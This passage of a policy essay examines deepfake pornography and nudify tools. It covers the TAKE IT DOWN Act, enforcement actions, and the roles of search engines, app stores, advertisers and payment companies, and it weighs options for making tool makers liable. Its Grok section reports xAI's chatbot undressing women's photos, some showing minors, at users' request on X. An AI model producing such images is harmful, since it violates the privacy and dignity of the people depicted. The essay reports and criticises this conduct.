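If the notice was true, one supplier's action closed the site after years of complaints to Google had failed to, which supports Hamlyn's wider claim that such sites depend on ordinary companies. The closure doesn't show that public pressure or the law made the supplier act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity rose on three other forums afterwards, and as far as anyone can tell, the closure didn't reduce the abuse overall.

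### Who has to act under the Take It Down Act

Hamlyn expected a criminal law to give campaigners leverage over companies even if few uploaders went to prison. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which has two parts, is the first federal law that could test his expectation.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act also criminalizes threatening to publish one in order to intimidate or extort, but it doesn't punish making or watching a deepfake.

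Congress limited the crime to fakes that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", so a crude face-swap may be legal. Someone who posts on MrDeepfakes might also argue that, given the site's name, no viewer would mistake the video for a real one, though that would be a poor reason to let the site stay up.

The second part requires a "covered platform" to remove a real or fake intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. A platform is covered if it is mainly a forum for what users post, as YouTube, Pornhub and 4chan are. It is also covered if it publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business, as MrDeepfakes would have been.

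The companies in the petition mostly escape:

- **Verizon** has no duty to remove anything as an internet provider, because Congress expressly excluded broadband providers.
- **Visa** is not a forum and doesn't host images. The Act doesn't mention payment companies.
- **Google** is covered through YouTube, but its search engine probably isn't, since it is not mainly a forum for users' posts. A victim could argue that Google regularly "makes available" such images by linking to them. That would be a stretch.

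The Act does not mention web hosts either, although a host is the most likely candidate for the company that brought down MrDeepfakes. So the Act puts its clearest duties on the sites that publish the abuse and lets most intermediaries continue as before.

The removal rule also falls well short of what Hamlyn wants for dedicated sites. If MrDeepfakes had survived, each of the 3,803 people named on it would have had to find the videos of herself and send a signed removal request, and the site could have complied with every request and stayed open.

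The criminal part could reach further, because Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, warned in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that a court might therefore hold a platform itself guilty of publishing, and it wanted Congress to rule that out. It also worried about false removal requests, which the final Act does little to deter. A company can't be sued for removing a lawful image in good faith, but it risks a fine if it leaves up an unlawful one.

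### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 companies to remind them of their duties (FTC, 2026). The recipients included Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, but not Verizon, Visa or Mastercard. Because Alphabet also owns YouTube, its letter does not establish whether the rule covers Google's search engine.

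The agency then warned 12 nudify websites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). In September it was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that doesn't take down intimate images, and it appears not to have sued any company under the Act. Four months is a short time for a federal agency to build a case, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how strict the FTC will be.

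Prosecutors have moved faster. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing deepfakes, among other crimes. In May, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of fake images and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Hamlyn's low opinion of local police may not apply to federal investigators.

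The case most like MrDeepfakes came in June, when US authorities seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com. It was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the US authorities, who passed evidence to France. French police then arrested the alleged operator in Nice. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). They also found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency from advertising at the man's home.

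This is much better evidence for Hamlyn's argument than the end of MrDeepfakes, because the cause is public. Once publishing the images was a federal crime, a judge could issue a warrant to seize the site's addresses. An American company runs the central register of .com names, so the warrant worked even though the alleged operator lived in France. The arrest was just as important, because a seizure doesn't delete the files, and an operator who is still free can move them to an address in another country.

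But the state, not campaigners, used the leverage, and the CFake case did not depend on persuading Google or an internet provider to act.

The evidence gives less support to his hope that a law would change people's consciences. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, just after the Act became law. Many users knew about the laws and were not worried by them, though people in communities devoted to sexual AI images are probably the hardest to deter. The researchers did find a measurable effect from a decision by Civitai, a large library of user-trained AI image models, to restrict models that imitate real people. Civitai had tightened its policies as the Act approached, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, so the law may have influenced the company even though it did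 not worry many users.

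## Nudify apps and the duties of AI tool makers

MrDeepfakes was an archive with a fixed address and a catalogue of named women, so losing one service provider could take it all offline. A nudify tool needs no archive, because the customer uploads one photograph and may share the result only in a school group chat. A search engine can delist the tool but can't remove a picture shared that way, and if the tool closes, its operator can relaunch it under a new name.

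The victim also has less information to act on than Taylor, who at least had Pornhub pages to report. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the press that the images these tools produce carry no marks linking them to a particular website (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024). A girl who finds a fake nude of herself therefore may not know which company to complain about. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, who investigated the trade for Indicator in July 2025, cite a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were under 18.

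Hamlyn's argument can still apply to nudify tools if they depend on ordinary companies, as MrDeepfakes did. They mostly do, but they hide it better than MrDeepfakes did.

### Search engines

In May 2025, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) identified 31 nudify sites with a combined 20.7 million visits that month. They also typed three common terms for such tools into Google, Yahoo and Bing, using a new account in the UK. All nine searches led to at least one tool within the first 20 results, and on Bing a tool was the first result every time.

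A larger survey, ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), covers 181 sites that together had about 40 million unique visitors a month. In the spring of 2026, the tools still appeared on the first page of results on all three search engines. Articles recommending them also ranked highly, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Delisting the tools would not remove those articles.

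The researchers also asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. Google and Microsoft each had a chatbot in the test, so both companies' chatbots withheld information that their search engines supplied. A search engine that indexes the whole web can't be as selective as a chatbot, but the refusals make it hard for either company to claim it has no view on whether people should get this information.

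Delisting would probably hurt nudify sites less than it would have hurt MrDeepfakes, which relied on search for most of its traffic. ISD, using modelled estimates, puts search at 25 per cent of traffic to the ten busiest nudify sites from December 2025 to February 2026. Just over half of visits came from people who typed the address or had saved it. Some of them must have first found the site through a search engine, so delisting could eventually reduce traffic by more than a quarter.

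Social media accounted for under 4 per cent of visits, but YouTube sent more than any other platform, about 1.8 million in three months. ISD found videos there promoting particular nudify apps and explaining how to get promotional codes. There was little evidence for Hamlyn's complaint about YouTube in 2023. There is more now, but it mostly concerns the promotion of apps, not the general deepfake tutorials he described.

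### App stores

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps and review apps before listing them, so they have less excuse for carrying one than a search engine has for linking to one. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, run by the US watchdog Campaign for Accountability, searched both stores and tested apps on pictures of AI-generated women. It reported in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* that 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could make a clothed woman appear naked or barely dressed. Apple said it removed 28 of them, and Google removed 31.

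The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals overstate the trade in fake nudes, because many of the apps were general video generators or face-swap tools that people also downloaded for other purposes, such as animating a picture of a dog. The revenue still matters because Apple and Google take up to 30 per cent of in-app purchases.

In April the project found that both stores were steering people towards such apps by running advertisements for them and suggesting search terms that led to more, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). About 40 per cent of the apps that came up could undress women. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. By June the search terms ISD had used in March returned nothing in either store.

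That dealt with the apps that advertised what they did. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, researchers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. Both stores now blocked the most explicit search terms, but by also searching broader terms, the researchers found 135 apps that could make sexual images and that the accounts could download. Parental controls did little because both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps to set age ratings. Apps that the companies had removed from the stores also kept working on the test phones.

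The increase from January's figures to 135 apps in October doesn't show that the problem grew, because the October search was much wider. The project reported $3.9 billion in revenue for the 135 apps, but most of that revenue must come from ordinary photo and video editing.

Three days after the project asked Apple for comment, the company explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rule against hidden features. The second change was needed because some apps that looked harmless, such as pet photo editors, showed some users a different interface that could make deepfakes. In November Wired reported that researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics had traced a network of these apps.

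林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that AI Forensics traced 444 records of nudify apps, but that on 11 September only 27 of the apps were in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes more than 400 of these apps and websites as freely available, which is too high for any one moment.

Apple blamed the developers, who it said had replaced the apps' web content after approval. That is a fair defence of the original review, but it does little to excuse Apple's later conduct, because Apple removed 19 of the apps only when journalists sent it the web addresses. Google had removed most of the network before Wired contacted it.

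### Advertising and payments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also bans promotion of nudify tools, but Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for them on Meta's platforms in 2025. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Mantzarlis (2026) counted another 11,336 between February and early September 2026. Meta eventually removed about 86 per cent of these, but they had already reached millions of users.

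More than half of the advertisements, 5,909 in all, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. The company's explanation, that criminals keep changing their tactics, can't account for why it missed those.

Both counts are incomplete, so they don't show that advertising fell in 2026. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the pattern of the one network it studied. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to that network.

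Compton argued for applying pressure through payment companies, but site operators have learned to disguise what customers are buying. Many of the 181 sites displayed the names or logos of mainstream payment companies, though ISD did not check that these payment options worked. When its researchers examined 28 sites closely, they found card payments passing through intermediaries that make it harder for card companies to recognise the seller. They found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about this. Some sites also accept a messaging service's in-app currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google, so the app stores can earn money from nudify tools they don't carry.

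One nudify site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commission to people who brought in customers, at up to 40 per cent of what those customers spent. If that is true, the customers spent at least $6.5 million.

Suppliers of web infrastructure are harder to avoid. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In the 2026 survey, 104 of the 181 sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack. So Hamlyn was right that a few ordinary companies could seriously disrupt these sites, although they are not the internet providers he named. The disruption might be brief, though, because ISD found groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, and it expects operators to move quickly unless several suppliers act together.

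### What officials and campaigners have asked for

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to search engine and payment companies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Search Engine, Payment App Companies* (2025), although it lists only 45 jurisdictions. They asked the search engine companies to show warnings and redirects like those that already appear when somebody searches for how to build a bomb. They asked the payment companies to cut off sellers as soon as the companies learned that the sellers were connected to deepfake tools or content.

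None of the companies appears to have replied publicly. The letters had little visible effect on search engines, which were still returning nudify tools on the first page seven months later. The request to payment companies had a built-in weakness because it applied only once a company learned what a seller was doing, and sellers take care to hide this.

Pressure on the app stores worked better. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps. He accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography by hosting the apps and taking a share of the payments, TechSpot reports. Apple then removed several apps, according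 to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

In nearly all of these cases, Apple removed apps after a watchdog, a journalist or a city lawyer gave it a list. The removals show that Apple can act quickly, but also that outsiders did much of the work of finding the apps.

### Grok

The largest demand concerned Grok, which is not a dedicated nudify tool but a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok, and by January 2026 X users were publicly replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok undress them. Some of the pictures showed minors. UltraViolet, a US women's rights group, published open letters to Apple and Google, each signed by 28 organisations, and its campaign page, *Reclaim the Domain*, calls on both companies to drop the app. Three Democratic senators made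 a similar demand, which also covered X. Both apps were still in both stores at the end of January, and no removal seems to have followed.

Apple and Google had removed dozens of small apps that month for doing much the same thing. The companies could argue that millions of people use X for other purposes, but that defence would be weaker for the separate Grok app. Neither company appears to have explained the difference in treatment.

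xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. ISD searched X for requests to change women's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April, most of them between late December and 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped producing the requested images.

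This is the best evidence that a tool maker can do something no search engine or card company can. It isn't conclusive, because requests and news coverage had both peaked before the second set of safeguards, and some of the fall may be due to users losing interest. The figures also count requests rather than images, and people who gave up on Grok could have gone to another tool.

### Whether removals reduced use

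Chiu's office has the longest record of closures. It sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten sites had closed and one company had accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). By February 2026, the office had sued the operators of 22 nudify tools (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

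The available traffic figures don't form a trend:

| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | The sites San Francisco first sued | More than 33 million | Los Angeles Times |
| May 2025 | 31 sites | 20.7 million | ISD |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten busiest of 181 sites | About 54 million | ISD |

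The last two rows both cover ten sites and are only a few months apart, but their figures differ by a factor of about five. The most likely reason is that the 2026 survey included face-swap and general image tools that could make sexual pictures, as well as sites built for nudifying.

Comparing figures from a single source is safer. Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose by 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025, a period that included the end of MrDeepfakes and the announcement of San Francisco's ten closures. Visits to one notorious site more than doubled. These increases are what one would expect if customers of closed sites had moved to those still open, but they don't prove it, because nobody has tracked what those customers did. The total might also have risen faster without the closures.

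Publicity can also increase interest in nudify apps. ISD found that when a British MP called for a ban on one app in 2021, Google searches for that app and similar ones rose. The original app is gone, but an identical replacement works. Other operators name defunct tools in their advertisements to attract people still searching for them. This suggests that closing tools one at a time has mostly moved users to other tools.

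### Laws against the tools

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in Britain on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to provide a nudify tool, according to ISD. It also requires the removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Sharing or creating a sexual deepfake was already a crime. The creation offence, which Parliament passed in 2025, took effect on 6 February 2026 and also covers asking somebody else to create one.

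Enforcement will be difficult. Only two of the 163 nudify sites accessible in the UK in April 2026 checked visitors' ages, although British law had required sites with pornography to do so since July 2025. One of the busiest sites has companies registered in England and Belize, and Estonian law governs its terms of service. A British prosecutor might reach the English company, but not necessarily the people or servers behind it.

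App stores are easier to find, but they do not have to carry out the illegal content risk assessments that the Online Safety Act requires of social networks and search engines. ISD wants ministers to close that gap. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends safety by design in its guidance on protecting women and girls, but the guidance is voluntary. Ofcom plans to report on companies' progress by mid-2027.

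European law, as ISD described it in October 2025, dealt with the images more than the tools. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of manipulated intimate material by 2027, and the AI Act of the same year requires labels on synthetic media. Neither measure banned the supply of nudify tools, and a label does little for the woman pictured. The ten busiest sites in the 2026 survey were available in the EU.

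### Consent, safety by design and supply-chain liability

A tool sold for undressing women without their consent is easy to judge, but it is harder to say what the maker of a general image tool owes to people its customers might abuse. Campaigners disagree about this.

Hamlyn judges deepfakes by consent and disclosure, as he did when defending the deepfake in the film. By that standard, a face-swap program is not wrong in itself, and the blame falls on the person who uses it against somebody like Taylor. He has not said publicly what the program's developer should have done beforehand.

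Amanda Manyame of Equality Now, a women's rights organisation, wants safety by design, which means that developers should prevent foreseeable abuse before they release a product. This would protect women without requiring them to discover the images first. It is also feasible, at least for apps that run on a company's own servers. After the Tech Transparency Project showed that a Polish company's dressing-up app could produce nudes, the company said it had released an update the same day with stronger checks on uploaded and generated pictures. Another developer's app blocked a request for a topless video on Apple phones but fulfilled it on Android. The developer has little excuse for not blocking it on both.

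The two approaches conflict when adults agree to a sexual deepfake. Hamlyn does not object to consensual pornography, but a filter that detects nudity can't tell whether people have consented, so it would block those adults too. That seems a minor restriction in an app for trying on clothes. The filter would not have affected "Another Body", because the film's face veil involves no nudity.

The Ban Deepfakes coalition wants legal liability for everyone in the supply chain, including developers. This would give companies a financial reason to adopt the design changes Manyame wants, and would let victims pursue a company with a known address when the operator is hiding. It would also make Apple and Google liable for apps they profit from.

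All three approaches have trouble with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Many nudify tools are built on general-purpose open models. Users can adapt one to imitate a particular woman from a handful of photographs, leaving no website to block or payment to refuse. Before release, a developer practising safety by design can, for example, remove pornography from the training data, which ISD notes often includes images of people who never consented. But others can add such images back later, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

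Hamlyn's principle would put the blame on the person who adapts the model, who is often anonymous and hard to catch. Supply-chain liability could also hold the original developer responsible. If developers were liable however careful they had been, few companies would risk releasing an open image model, and artists and researchers would lose a tool they use lawfully. Liability for failing to take reasonable precautions would be fairer, though it would leave some victims with no one to sue. It could also cover the public model libraries where people share models adapted to imitate real women. Those libraries can still refuse to distribute a model after its developer has lost control of it, as Civitai did when it restricted models of real people.
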